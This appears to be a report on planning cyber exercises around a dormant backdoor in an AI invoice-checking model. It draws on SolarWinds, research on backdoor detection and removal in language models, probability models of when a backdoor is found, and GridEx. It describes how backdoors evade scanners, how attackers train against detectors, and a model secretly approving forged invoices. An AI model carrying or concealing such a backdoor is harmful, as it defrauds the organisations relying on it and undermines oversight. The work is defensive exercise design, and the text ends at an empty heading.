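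*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With only 13 clean models, even a scanner that wrongly flags a fifth of clean models would raise no false alarms about one time in twenty. Backdoors with variable output were harder to detect. When the hidden behaviour was writing insecure code, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most but not all of six models. Haselhorst and colleagues looked for the memorised examples in one of their own backdoored models and found only weak evidence of them.

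Haselhorst and colleagues' own method is better suited to triggers that are topics. They train a clean reference model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Since those prompts don't include the trigger, the reference learns the normal behaviour without the backdoor, and the two models should differ most on prompts near the trigger. For the Harry Potter backdoor, triggered prompts scored about 204 standard deviations above ordinary ones, and near misses scored fewer than 4. For the backdoor with two conditions, the scores were about 7 and 4, a much less obvious signal. An auditor also needs test prompts reasonably close to the unknown trigger. The researchers specified a few groups of such prompts by hand, arguing that any large collection would contain them.

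Khilar's method looks for triggers in a suspect model's weights, without running the model. It compares the suspect with the original base model and a handful of clean adaptations, and searches for tokens to which the suspect has become unusually sensitive. In 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors on two small models, the top candidate out of tens of thousands was part of the real trigger. An attacker who knew the method and trained against it reduced its success to zero without weakening the backdoor. The result is also weak evidence about commercial models. Khilar makes no claim about models much above a billion parameters, and Reese and colleagues found that weight analysis gets much worse as models grow.

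Detectors can also work less well when a backdoor is unreliable. Reese and colleagues describe four detectors that scored perfectly on TrojAI's language-model test, where every trigger worked more than 95 per cent of the time. On 12 models with less reliable triggers, their results varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. A similar change made little difference in an earlier round with question-answering models. A supplier's scan might therefore miss the same weak backdoor that leaves the finance office with many failed forgeries.

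All three of these methods need the model's files, which a finance office that buys a finished product usually doesn't have. Its players would have to ask the supplier for a scan report or hire someone with access. If the control team gives them a scanner result, the scenario should specify who ran the scan and on which version of the model.

Finding the trigger would not repair the product. Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem, because defenders can't be sure that nothing remains. After Khilar restored the original values of all the weights that had revealed the trigger, the backdoor still worked 97 per cent of the time. This may be partly because the internal features that detect a trigger do not necessarily control the behaviour, as *LLM Forensics* (2026) found in models that switch language in response to a trigger. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues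 tried to switch off backdoors in 16 models by adjusting the models' internal activity during use. No single adjustment worked across a whole model family without damaging the models. Adjustments based on the trigger did better, but a user would not normally know the trigger. If players ask the supplier for a quick patch, the control team should make them consider replacing the model or working without it.

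### Backdoors that provably escape detection

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan classifier. The company can plant a backdoor that lets it obtain any decision by changing a few insignificant details of an application. They call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish the backdoored classifier $\tilde h$ from an honestly trained one, $h$. In standard cryptographic notation, every efficient test $A$ must satisfy

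$$\left|\Pr[A(\tilde h)=1]-\Pr[A(h)=1]\right| \le \mathrm{negl}(\lambda)$$

where $A$ outputs 1 when it judges a model backdoored, and $\mathrm{negl}(\lambda)$ is a quantity that quickly becomes tiny as the security parameter $\lambda$, roughly the length of the attacker's secret key, increases.

The strength of this guarantee depends on what the tester can see. If the bank can only submit applications and read the decisions, the result applies to any classifier. The construction uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. The backdoor acts when an application carries a valid hidden signature, so finding an input that exposes it is as hard as forging a signature. Even someone who has seen triggered applications cannot make a new one. If the bank can inspect all the weights and the training data, the proofs apply to only two simple kinds of network and assume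 that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve. Khilar recounts how later researchers extended such results to some image models.

These proofs concern attackers who control how the model is built. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, shows that someone who can only poison labelled training examples is more limited. Let $V(x)$ be the rule that decides whether input $x$ is a trigger. If training on the attacker's examples can teach the model this rule, a defender with the weights and an equal number of labelled examples can use the same training procedure to learn a copy, $V'$. Suppose the backdoor fails on a share $\varepsilon_1$ of triggers and acts by mistake on a share $\varepsilon_0$ of other inputs. The copy is then wrong with probability

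$$\Pr[V'(x)\neq V(x)] \le \varepsilon_1\Pr[V(x)=1]+\varepsilon_0\Pr[V(x)=0] \le \max(\varepsilon_0,\varepsilon_1)$$

A rule too hard for the defender to learn is also too hard for the attacker to install in this way. Kaneko's experiments on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were consistent with this, as every effective backdoor could be reconstructed.

A defender needs labelled examples of the trigger. Kaneko suggests getting them through deliberate attack testing or analysis after an incident, but while the backdoor is dormant there is no incident to analyse. In November the city's investigators have one forged invoice, while the attacker may have used hundreds of examples, so the theorem guarantees little until the investigators find more.

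### What a scenario may assume in late 2026

An exercise designer can assume that the invoice checker passed its acceptance tests, worked normally for months and then approved a forged invoice. The supplier can also have a clean scan, because Microsoft's scanner missed 5 of 41 backdoors of the type it handles best. The scenario therefore doesn't need a cryptographically undetectable backdoor, which would be harder to justify in a large language model.

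An attacker could also plausibly tamper with a model at several points in the supply chain. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trained to betray* that poisoned datasets and poisoned copies of models can lead coding agents to run malicious code. In *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, Pogorelec (2026) reports on Lazarus, which implants a backdoor through small changes to a model, without retraining. If a planning committee doubts that a backdoor from January would survive the accounting-software firm's training in March, the designer can have the attacker alter the firm's finished model at the end of March instead. This shortens the longest dwell time from ten months to about eight, but the city's own dwell time is still seven months.

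A date trigger could hit dozens of offices in the same week if they all use identical copies of one product. A backdoor in a shared base model is less believable if it works equally well in ten products that different companies have retrained on different data. A scenario in which only some of those products are affected fits the evidence better and gives players from different organisations a reason to compare what they have seen.

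These assumptions rest on laboratory experiments, mostly with models far smaller than the leading commercial ones. Under them, a dormant backdoor in the invoice checker's weights would not contact its creator, slow the computer down or leave a suspicious program for the IT department to find. If the control team wants players to discover the backdoor before the first forged invoice, the clue has to come from somewhere else, such as the supplier's training records, an accidental activation or a warning from another customer.

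## Carrying the SolarWinds timeline over to a rare trigger

An exercise designer who reuses the length of the SolarWinds compromise is likely to reuse its sequence of events as well. Each step in that sequence helped determine how long the compromise went undetected, so the same number of months suits a backdoored model only if the same steps also suit it.

| Step | At SolarWinds | With a backdoored model |
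|---|---|---|
| A trusted release spreads the implant | Signed update, up to 18,000 downloads | Holds, though retrained copies may behave differently |
| A quiet period follows | Built-in timer of 12 to 14 days | Depends on the trigger, and may never end |
| An operator picks the victims | By answering the backdoor's address lookup | Holds only if the attacker can send the trigger |
| An outsider discovers it | A security firm that was also a customer | Plausible for the cause, but a user will probably see the first bad result |
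| Removing the release restores trust | Only where the operators had gone no further | Ends the activations but leaves past decisions to check |

### Testing the analogy step by step

The trusted release is the easiest step to carry over, because the city trusted its supplier just as Orion's customers did. Nexus SecOps' *AI Model Supply Chain Poisoning*, a fictional scenario, uses an openly published model instead. A new contributor uploads a model that classifies text by tone, and it is downloaded 14,217 times and ends up in 38 working systems. Orion customers installed the update on different days, Mandiant as late as July, but a supplier that runs the model on its own servers can move every customer to an altered model overnight, giving them all the same adoption date.

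SUNBURST stayed dormant until its timer ran out. A model's backdoor activates only when the model receives its trigger input, which may happen within hours or never, so an exercise has no standard dormant period to copy.

The two cases differ most in how the attacker chooses victims. SUNBURST's operators used the reply to the malware's address lookup. According to CISA's *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies*, that reply could direct selected customers' servers to another address for further orders. The invoice checker's backdoor sends no reports, so an attacker with a fixed-phrase trigger must find out some other way that a victim uses the product, but can still target that victim by sending it a marked invoice. If the trigger is a topic or a date, the attacker does not choose individual victims.

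The same connection gave defenders a way to stop SUNBURST. By 15 December 2020, two days after the disclosure, several companies had arranged for its lookups to receive a reply that shut it down. CISA judged that this prevented any future use of the implants, except where the intruders had already moved to other channels. Nobody can switch off a set of weights from outside in this way. The nearest equivalent is for a supplier that hosts the model to withdraw it from every customer at once.

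Discovery by an outsider is plausible, though less typical than SolarWinds suggests. In Mandiant's 2025 investigations, organisations found the first evidence themselves 52 per cent of the time, heard from an outside party in 34 per cent of cases and heard from the attackers in 14 per cent. With a finished AI product, the user and whoever has the model's files will probably share the investigation, because the user sees the bad payment but only someone with the files can examine the weights.

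Outsiders do search public models. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) describes a researcher's scan of all 3.27 million public models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share them. The scan found five malicious models, two of them within days of their upload. But these contained a hidden Windows program and tampered chat templates, not a backdoor learned in training.

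Removing the release did not restore trust even among SolarWinds' customers. CISA allowed organisations to rebuild Orion and resume using it if the backdoor had done nothing beyond its first lookups. Where the operators had gone further, CISA told organisations to treat the whole environment as compromised. In *Remediating Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise* (2021), it warned the leaders of these organisations that evicting the intruders would mean disconnecting the network from the internet for several days.

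A finance office has an easier task if its invoice checker could only approve or reject invoices, because replacing the checker ends the activations and leaves no intruder on the network. But replacement doesn't recover the lost money, and other copies may remain in use. Faisal reports that one copy of the five malicious models was still available on another site after Hugging Face had disabled them. Further training is an unreliable substitute for replacement. In *Malice in Agentland* (2025), reinforcement learning improved a poisoned agent's ordinary work without removing the backdoor.

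### Replacing the borrowed months with a calculation

The quiet period and the wait for discovery both depend on how often the trigger appears. Take a trigger that occurs by chance in ordinary work, such as a rare kind of payment. Let $p$ be the chance that a request contains the trigger, $N$ the number of requests a day, and $d$ the chance that someone recognises an activation and traces it to the model. Assume for now that requests are independent, $p$ is constant, and the backdoor acts whenever its trigger appears.

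Let $m$ be the average number of requests up to and including the first trigger. There is always at least one request. With probability $1-p$ it doesn't contain the trigger, and the wait starts again from the beginning. So

$$m = 1 + (1-p)\,m, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad m = \frac{1}{p}$$

At $N$ requests a day, the mean time to first activation is

$$T_{\text{act}} = \frac{1}{pN}$$

A request leads to discovery only if it contains the trigger and someone also traces the result, which has probability $pd$. The same argument then gives the mean time to discovery:

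$$T_{\text{disc}} = \frac{1}{pNd}$$

By then the backdoor has acted $1/d$ times on average, counting the activation that exposes it. Before release, each test misses the trigger with probability $1-p$, so $n$ independent tests all miss it with probability

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}$$

Suppose 50 banks use the same model to check payments. Each sends it 20,000 requests a day, and the trigger appears in one request in 10 million. An acceptance test of 10,000 requests will miss the backdoor with probability $(1-10^{-7})^{10{,}000}$, or about 99.9 per cent. Suppose also that $d$ is 2 per cent.

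| | One bank alone | All 50 banks |
|---|---|---|
| Requests a day | 20,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Mean time to first activation | 500 days | 10 days |
| Mean time to discovery | 25,000 days (68 years) | 500 days |
| Mean activations by discovery | 50 | 50 |

After 500 days the backdoor has activated about 50 times across the 50 banks, or once per bank on average. Because the activations fall at random, the probability that a particular bank has had none is $e^{-1}$, or 37 per cent, so about 18 banks would have nothing in their records to find. A bank that relied on its own staff would take 68 years on average to discover the backdoor, which is longer than it is likely to keep the product.

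These are averages of widely varying times. The chance of a discovery within $t$ days is approximately

$$\Pr(T \le t) = 1 - e^{-t/T_{\text{disc}}}$$

For the 50 banks, the median time to discovery is 347 days. There is a 5 per cent chance of discovery within 26 days and a 5 per cent chance that it takes more than four years. An early Orion customer could have been exposed for 263 days, which is well within this range, and the banks would have a 41 per cent chance of discovery by then. Mandiant's overall median of 14 days is outside the range, and the banks would have less than a 3 per cent chance of discovery that early.

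If $p$ is constant, the average wait for an activation is still 500 days after a bank has used the model for a year without one. Players may argue that a year of good service shows the product can be trusted, and the control team should be ready for that argument.

$d$ is the hardest of the three quantities to estimate, because it depends on staff both noticing a bad payment and tracing it to the model. The US Justice Department noticed something strange about its Orion server but did not trace the cause. If staff question one bad payment in five, and one in ten of those inquiries leads to the model, $d$ is 2 per cent. Raising $d$ to 10 per cent would cut the banks' mean time to discovery from 500 days to 100, and the number of activations from 50 to 10. The control team sets $p$ and $N$ when it writes the scenario, but $d$ describes the players' own organisations, so it is the quantity an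 exercise can test.

The formula includes no time for tracing. In the city's case, 107 days pass between the forged invoice and the auditor's question. A delay that long at the banks would raise the average to 607 days and allow about 11 more activations.

Discovery can also come from someone who has never seen an activation. In Nexus SecOps' scenario, academic researchers find the backdoor in an audit 112 days after the model's publication. If such audits succeed at an average rate of $a$ per day, the mean time to discovery becomes

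$$T_{\text{disc}} = \frac{1}{pNd + a}$$

An audit that would succeed once in three years on average shortens the banks' 500 days to about 343, and the single bank's 68 years to just under three.

The result also depends on how many products contain the backdoor. If only three in ten of the sector's requests go to affected models, $N$ falls to 300,000. The first activation then takes 33 days on average, and discovery takes more than four and a half years.

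### What a clean test result is worth

Surgeons have a similar problem when a new operation has produced no disasters so far. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend a simple formula known as the rule of three. If an event has not happened in $n$ cases, with $n$ above 30, the upper limit of the 95 per cent confidence interval for its probability is $3/n$. The rule follows from the chance of missing the event every time:

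$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 10,000 clean tests, the limit is 3 in 10,000. At a million requests a day, the backdoor could activate up to 300 times a day or not at all. Lowering the limit to one in 10 million would require 30 million clean tests, as many requests as all 50 banks send in a month.

The rule also requires independent events with a constant probability, as O'Reilly's *Statistics for Business* points out, and acceptance tests often don't meet this requirement. A bank might generate 10,000 test payments by changing the names and amounts in 200 templates. If the trigger is a type of payment missing from all 200, the extra tests add almost no information, and the realistic limit is closer to 3 in 200. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) makes the same point about repeating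 one harmless prompt, which works only if that prompt already has some chance of setting off the backdoor.

The rate of one in 10 million is an assumption, and measured rates of accidental activation are much higher. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) reports that backdoors in three models activated by mistake on 0.8 to 1.2 per cent of 5,000 general-purpose queries when the trigger was one word, and on about 0.1 per cent when it was a combination of four or five. At 0.1 per cent, the banks would have 1,000 activations a day, and 10,000 acceptance tests would produce about ten. With $d$ at 2 per cent and no delay in tracing, discovery would take little more than an hour on average. The example therefore needs a much more specific trigger than those tested. A test on 5,000 queries cannot confirm a rate as low as one in 10 million, because even a result of no accidental activations would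 only put the upper limit at 0.06 per cent, which is 6,000 times the assumed rate.

Researchers have tried to predict rare behaviour without running millions of tests. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. They measure how likely each query is to produce the unwanted behaviour, even if it did not do so when first tried. If query $i$ has probability $p_i$, the chance of at least one bad output in $n$ queries is

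$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

With every $p_i$ equal to $p$, this is one minus the chance that $n$ tests all miss. In practice a few queries carry most of the risk. Jones and colleagues convert each probability into a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p_i)$. Among the highest scores, the share of queries above a given score, $S(\psi)$, roughly follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

$$\log S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b$$

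The method fits a line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extends it to untried queries. When it used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 per cent of its forecasts about misuse, such as requests for dangerous chemistry, were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across all settings for that task, 72 per cent of forecasts were that close, and about a third were too low.

The method would probably fail on the banks' backdoor. It relies on near misses, queries that produce the behaviour about once in a thousand tries, as evidence that a worse query exists. A model whose backdoor has an exact trigger can behave normally on every query without it, which leaves no trend to extrapolate. A backdoor that also responds to garbled versions of its trigger might produce a trend, but Jones and colleagues experimented on misuse and on misaligned choices such as seeking power, not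 on planted triggers. Their forecasts covered at most a thousand times as many queries as the test set, whereas in 500 days the banks send 50,000 times as many requests as they tested. Jones and colleagues also assume that test queries resemble later ones, and warn that adversaries may adapt.

Another approach is to make the rare behaviour happen more often and study the results. In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) collected a billion responses from a small model, 50 million for each of 20 prompts, and used them to compare methods of producing behaviours with probabilities between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100,000. No method both took little compute and was faithful to how the behaviour naturally occurs. Special instructions took little compute but gave unrepresentative examples. Training the model on genuine examples came closest, but finding each example of a behaviour with probability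 $p$ takes $1/p$ attempts on average. The rarest of these behaviours was still 100 times as common as the banks' trigger, and the researchers knew what they were looking for, whereas a bank testing for an unknown backdoor does not.

### When someone else sets the date

The chance model fails for the city's finance office. If the office handles 200 invoices a day, a trigger found in one invoice in 10 million would turn up by accident about once every 137 years. The payment on 5 August makes sense only if somebody sent the marked invoice deliberately. In that case the office's ordinary work no longer determines $p$, and $1/(pN)$ doesn't predict the date of the first activation. The attacker chooses that date, and in an exercise the control team chooses it on the attacker's behalf.

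The chance of discovery still matters. If the attacker sends $k$ forged invoices and the backdoor approves them all, the chance that nobody traces any of them is

$$(1-d)^k$$

With $d$ at 2 per cent, an attacker who stops after 10 invoices has an 82 per cent chance of staying undetected. The odds are about even at 34 invoices and fall to 36 per cent at 50. An attacker who sends one every two weeks and never stops will last 700 days on average. If the attacker stops early, the mean time to discovery is no longer meaningful, because the backdoor may never be discovered. The attacker also learns from the payment that the backdoor works, and so doesn't need the kind of lookup that SUNBURST made.

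In the city's scenario, the first forged invoice leads to discovery. If $d$ is 2 per cent, the chance of that is one in 50. A designer can make the discovery more plausible by giving the city unusually good auditors or by adding earlier forgeries that nobody questioned. Adding earlier forgeries also gives the players more to find and a larger loss to explain.

A date trigger breaks the formulas differently, because the chance $p$ is zero until the date arrives and may be close to one afterwards. Ten thousand tests on invoices dated this year will all miss a backdoor that acts only on invoices dated after 1 January next year, but a single test invoice with a later date could expose it. Testing with future dates takes little effort, so players acting as the supplier might reasonably be held accountable for skipping it.

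Criminals have already used calendar triggers in ordinary software. Pandya (2025), in *9 Malicious NuGet Packages Deliver Time-Delayed Destructive Payloads*, examined nine components published in 2023 and 2024 on NuGet, a public library for software developers, and downloaded 9,488 times in total. One of the database components was set to start crashing programs after 8 August 2027, and others after 29 November 2028. After its date, each component had a 20 per cent chance of ending the program every time it queried the database. Pandya estimates that a shop making 100 queries a minute would have its program crash in about three seconds, which is again $1/(pN)$, with $p$ at 0.2.

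Pandya's company, Socket, reported the components in November 2025, 21 months before the earliest of those dates. It could find them before any delayed activation because the dates were written in readable code. Model weights contain no such line, so a backdoor in a model with the same delay would be harder to expose in advance. The delay also makes investigation harder. Pandya observes that developers who installed the components in 2024 may have changed jobs by the time the code activates, leaving nobody who remembers why the organisation chose them.

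Some triggers appear by chance, but more often at some times than at others. If the trigger is any claim for flood repairs, it may appear once in 10 million requests in a dry year and once in a thousand in the week after a flood. The banks would go from one activation every ten days to 1,000 a day. A yearly average would hide this, so a designer should estimate $p$ separately for quiet and busy periods.

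### Staggered and simultaneous activation

The same backdoor can therefore affect a sector through a series of separate errors or all at once. In the staggered case, an activation occurs somewhere in the sector about every ten days, usually at a different bank from the last. Each bank sees one odd payment and has good reason to blame a clerk's mistake. It takes at least two cases to see a pattern, and the mean time to a second activation is $2/(pN)$, which is 1,000 days at one bank but only 20 across the sector.

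The exercise tests the banks' willingness to share small, embarrassing errors. Suppose staff question one bad payment in five, as before, but now report it to a shared body even if they can't explain it. The sector will have two suspicious payments to compare after 100 days on average. If that comparison leads investigators to the model, the banks find the backdoor in 100 days instead of the 500 they would need separately. The control team can test this willingness directly by giving each bank one suspicious payment and seeing whether anyone tells the others.

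In the simultaneous case, it is fairly obvious that something is wrong. If a date trigger makes the model mishandle every payment from 1 January, the sector passes 50 activations in about four seconds. How quickly staff react then matters far more than how rare the trigger was. Capacity is strained because all the banks need the same supplier, the same outside specialists and a manual substitute for the same product.

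Suppose an investigation at one bank takes specialists 20 days, and the available firms can work for five banks at a time. If activations were staggered at 0.1 a day and each led to an investigation, an average of $0.1 \times 20 = 2$ investigations would be in progress, well within capacity. If all 50 banks call on the same morning, the firms need ten rounds of 20 days, and the last banks wait 180 days for their investigation to begin. Manual checking has a similar limit. If each clerk can check 100 payments a day, a bank would need 200 clerks to replace the model, and it could not borrow them from other banks in the same position.

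Staggered activation leaves investigators with far more old records to review than a common date does. By the time the banks discover the backdoor, the model has processed about 500 million requests, of which roughly 50 went wrong. Investigators can search for the trigger if they know it, but if they don't, a random sample of 100,000 old payments has only a 1 per cent chance of containing a bad one. With a common date, the suspect payments are those since 1 January, and the months before may contain no harm. Designers should therefore prefer staggered activation if they want players to dig through old records, and a common date if they want players to decide which services to keep running.

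The SolarWinds intruders attacked selected victims over months, but CISA ordered every federal civilian agency to disconnect Orion on the same day. The banks would face the same demand after 500 days of scattered errors, and about 18 of them would have to stop using a product that had never failed them. Their executives could reasonably ask whether a few dozen bad payments elsewhere justify stopping 20,000 checks a day. An exercise can give players that choice by setting the staggered activations in the past and having the supplier announce the backdoor to all 50 banks on the same afternoon.

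## Where the scenario clock starts: intrusion, activation or discovery

An exercise that begins when the supplier tells all 50 banks about the backdoor starts at discovery, and the players have to reconstruct what happened earlier. The control team could also start the same scenario at activation, with the first bad payment, or at intrusion, on the day the banks installed the product. Each starting point tests different decisions and often different people.

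### Four places to start

The city's finance office could begin play on any of four dates.

| Play begins at | Scenario clock | What players have to do | What the scenario assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | April, when the office installs the invoice checker | Question the supplier, agree terms, choose how long to keep logs, then deal with whatever follows | That the office installs the product |
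| Weak early signs | June, when the checker approves a duplicate invoice | Notice something minor, record it and pass it on | The contract, the settings and the logs |
| Activation | 20 November, when the auditor asks about the bridge survey | Find the cause while still paying suppliers | That somebody noticed the harm |
| Discovery | Late November, when the supplier announces the backdoor | Contain it, check old payments, tell those affected, recover | Detection and diagnosis |

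Only an intrusion start tests the decision to buy, but the scenario would end if the players refused the product. The control team needs a contingency inject for that case, such as an order from the city manager to install the checker anyway, and the evaluators should still credit the refusal. It is better to focus on choices that let the scenario continue whatever the players decide, such as the contract's terms on reporting incidents. For players acting as the developer of the base model, the clock would start in January instead.

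Starting the clock at weak early signs tests whether anyone takes a small oddity seriously before it has cost any money. The duplicate invoice in June is a real clue because its reference number resembles the marked pattern, but a busy clerk could reasonably blame a software fault.

Starting the clock at activation works best when the harm is visible at once. If a date trigger makes the model mishandle every payment from 1 January, for example, the players start with a broken service and no explanation. But when the checker approves a forged invoice on 5 August, nobody at the city sees anything wrong, so players starting on that date would have nothing to respond to. The table therefore uses the auditor's question, 107 days later, as the starting point.

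Defenders can discover a backdoor before it causes harm. According to *Does practice make perfect?* (Culler, 2024), bugs in Triton, malware that targeted industrial safety systems in 2017, led defenders to discover it before it executed. A supplier might likewise find the invoice checker's backdoor in July. The players would then have no loss to investigate, but they would still have to decide whether to stop using the product.

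### The argument for starting at discovery

A planner could argue that play should begin at discovery, when someone announces that the model is compromised, because the exercise is meant to test response and players cannot act on a compromise they don't know about. The planner could add that exercise time is short, and any hour spent on the quiet months before discovery is lost to response.

The organisation that commissions an exercise decides whether it is meant to test response. The premise clearly holds for a meeting of chief executives and ministers, who would not be examining odd invoices in June. It is weaker for the people who run the product, because much of their response comes before anyone calls the problem a compromise. The US Justice Department, for example, saw odd server traffic but failed to trace it to Orion, and an exercise that opened with SolarWinds' announcement would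 have left out that step.

In the banks' figures, an announcement raises the chance of tracing an activation to the model from 2 per cent to 100 per cent. The players may then perform very well, but their performance doesn't show whether they would have traced the activation to the model without being told.

Players can't act on a backdoor they don't know about, but while it is hidden they can still make decisions that affect what the investigators can do in November. In April the finance office decides how long to keep the checker's logs, and a limit of 180 days instead of 90 would preserve the entry for 5 August until the auditor asks about it. In June a clerk either closes the complaint about the duplicate invoice or sends it to the supplier. In September the supplier offers an update, and someone decides whether to ask what has changed.

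These decisions take up little of the limited exercise time. Three of them at 15 minutes each take 45 minutes, an eighth of a six-hour exercise.

The planner can fairly reply that exercises opening with a crisis also expose earlier omissions. CISA's *Cyber Storm IX* (2024) describes a three-day functional exercise with more than 2,200 participants, in which attackers exploited badly configured cloud services. Many customers were surprised to learn how little their cloud providers could see of the customers' own data and systems during an incident. They should have understood that division of responsibility when they bought the service, but they learned it in the exercise without replaying the purchase. Similarly, the North American electricity industry included a pandemic in its 2017 exercise. Jesse Sythe, who now manages that exercise series, recalled in ArmorText's *From Simulation to Application*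 that many utilities found their pandemic plans were inadequate or that they had none.

Starting the clock at discovery can therefore show the finance office that its logs are missing, provided the control team uses the office's real retention period, but it can't show why the office chose ninety days or whether the same people would choose differently when faced with a storage bill. This limitation matters only if those people are in the exercise, because lawyers and security staff who had no part in buying the checker would learn little from acting out the purchase.

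Starting with an outside announcement is also realistic, since outside parties gave the first warning in about a third of Mandiant's 2025 investigations. Starting at discovery suits exercises about leadership, public communication or coordination across a sector, but not exercises meant to test whether an office would have found the backdoor itself.

### Players who expect something to be wrong

The harder objection to an early start is that the players know they are in an exercise. A real clerk sees the duplicate invoice among thousands of others, while a player sees it among twelve injects and assumes that somebody planted it. If the players find the backdoor this way, the result probably exaggerates how well the office would do on a normal day.

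How much the control team tells players beforehand matters. Culler draws lessons from Liberty Eclipse, an annual US exercise in which a team led by Idaho National Laboratory attacks real grid equipment on a test network. Organisers can tell players nothing in advance, which Culler considers the most realistic approach, tell them what kinds of activity to watch for each day, or tell them exactly what to look for and when. Culler concludes that no single approach will satisfy such varied participants. In an exercise about a hidden backdoor, though, naming the kind of activity is already a large hint, and an invitation with "AI supply-chain compromise" in its title would give away the diagnosis before the exercise starts.

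False leads reduce the value of that hint. Suppose the finance office has five oddities to explain, and only the duplicate invoice comes from the model. The others are a clerk's typing error, a supplier that changed its bank account, a delayed software update and a payment that two departments each thought the other had approved. If the players take the five in random order and spend half an hour on each, the duplicate invoice will be the third they examine, on average, and they will need 90 minutes to resolve it instead of 30. Every false lead should have an explanation that the players can find. Otherwise they cannot rule it out and will reasonably complain that the control team wasted their time.

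False leads still leave players confident that one of the oddities matters. The control team can remove that confidence by running some sessions in which the model is sound, and by not revealing until the debrief which kind of session it was. In a sector exercise with 20 offices, ten could receive the backdoored checker and ten a clean one that let the duplicate through because of an ordinary fault. Let $h$ be the share of offices with the backdoor that suspect tampering, and $f$ the share of offices without it that do. The useful result is the difference

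$$h - f$$

Suppose eight of the ten backdoored offices suspect tampering. If seven of the ten clean offices do too, the players mostly suspect tampering because they are in an exercise. If only one clean office does, they are responding to the evidence. If those nine suspicious offices were spread at random, eight or more of them would be backdoored only about three times in a thousand.

Few organisations have 20 teams, and a manager may object to giving up a day for a session without an attack. That objection is much weaker if the session has another purpose. For example, an office can practise paying its suppliers during a software outage and learn something useful whether or not the model is compromised.

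### GridEx VII and its dormant threat

The 2017 pandemic exercise was part of GridEx, the North American electricity industry's security exercise. The Electricity Information Sharing and Analysis Center (E-ISAC), part of the industry's reliability body NERC, has held GridEx every two years since 2011. GridEx VII, held in November 2023, is the best-known large exercise to start its scenario with a dormant threat.

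The exercise had two parts. On 14 and 15 November, staff at more than 250 organisations responded to simulated cyber and physical attacks in what the E-ISAC calls distributed play. On 16 November, according to Daily Energy Insider, executives met in Washington and online for a tabletop exercise. About 230 people from 75 organisations took part in the tabletop. The E-ISAC divided it into acts. In the first, "A Dormant Threat Awakens", a hard-to-detect threat becomes active and compromises the software that grid operators use to receive data from power plants and transmission facilities. The fourth act takes place a month later.

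Despite the title, the executives don't play the dormant period. Their first act opens when the threat becomes active, so the scenario starts at activation and treats dormancy as background. This would be a serious omission for a finance office testing its own detection, but it suits the 230 people who attended. Sythe describes the executive tabletop as being about coordination between the industry and the American and Canadian governments, much of which happens only after something has gone wrong.

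The improvement Sythe describes after GridEx VII also concerned response. In recent exercises, coordination between leaders had begun to break down whenever the scenario disrupted mobile networks or the internet. The E-ISAC and the industry's leadership council therefore spent about six months evaluating more resilient ways to communicate. This lesson was valuable, but a scenario involving a storm or a bomb could have revealed the same problem. GridEx VII shows that a large exercise can use dormancy as a premise, but it doesn't show whether utilities would have found the threat while it was dormant.

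Real dormant intrusions in the sector can last far longer than any GridEx. SecurityWeek reported that an intruder stayed in the US grid for 300 days through a small Massachusetts utility. A two-day exercise played at natural speed would cover less than 1 per cent of that period.

### Phases before the main exercise

For GridEx VIII in November 2025, PJM, which operates the grid in all or part of 13 US states, scheduled a "pre-drill Move 0" for 10 to 14 November, before the main exercise, Moves 1 to 4, on 18 and 19 November (Figuli, 2025, *2025 NERC GridEx VIII November DTS Meeting*). PJM tested its notification system on 10 November, but the schedule doesn't describe the content of Move 0. The schedule shows that a large operator can fit a five-day preliminary phase around normal work, but not that the phase contained early signs of an attack.

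NERC published its lessons from GridEx VIII on 2 March 2026. According to the American Public Power Association, they include recommendations from the distributed play and the executive tabletop, and planned improvements for GridEx IX in 2027. RTO Insider's *GridEx VIII Highlighted Areas for Improvement* (2026) describes the scenario as a sporting event, drones and military threats. Players can see such threats coming, so GridEx VII remains the closer precedent for a dormant backdoor. Registration for GridEx IX was open by October 2026, according to Gate 15's *E-ISAC’s Jesse Sythe on GridEx, Resilience, Fromage, and MTV!* (2026).

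Events held before an exercise are not necessarily part of its scenario. The three seminars and three tabletop exercises that CISA held before Cyber Storm IX were meant to introduce participants to exercises and prepare them for the main event, and did not represent a hidden period.

The finance office could use a preliminary phase to deliver weak signs during an ordinary working week. On Monday the control team sends a release note from the supplier, on Tuesday a question about the licence fee, on Wednesday a clerk's complaint about the duplicate invoice and on Friday a reminder about training. Every message needs an exercise label so that nobody mistakes it for real business. Labelling only the complaint would reveal that it is the clue. By the time the main exercise opens the following week, the evaluators know who recorded the complaint and who deleted it.

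This takes little preparation. Graham explains in *GridEx VIII* that the E-ISAC now offers small utilities GridEx-in-a-Box, a shortened exercise with one physical and one cyber scenario, from which planners can pick the injects they want. One planner at the city could manage four or five early messages in the same way.

A preliminary week can test whether people record and report a small oddity. It can't reproduce how much people forget in five months, because the clerk who received the complaint on Wednesday will still remember it the next Tuesday. The players also know the exercise is coming, unless the control team conceals the preliminary phase, as happened in a French AI exercise.

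### Jumping over the quiet months

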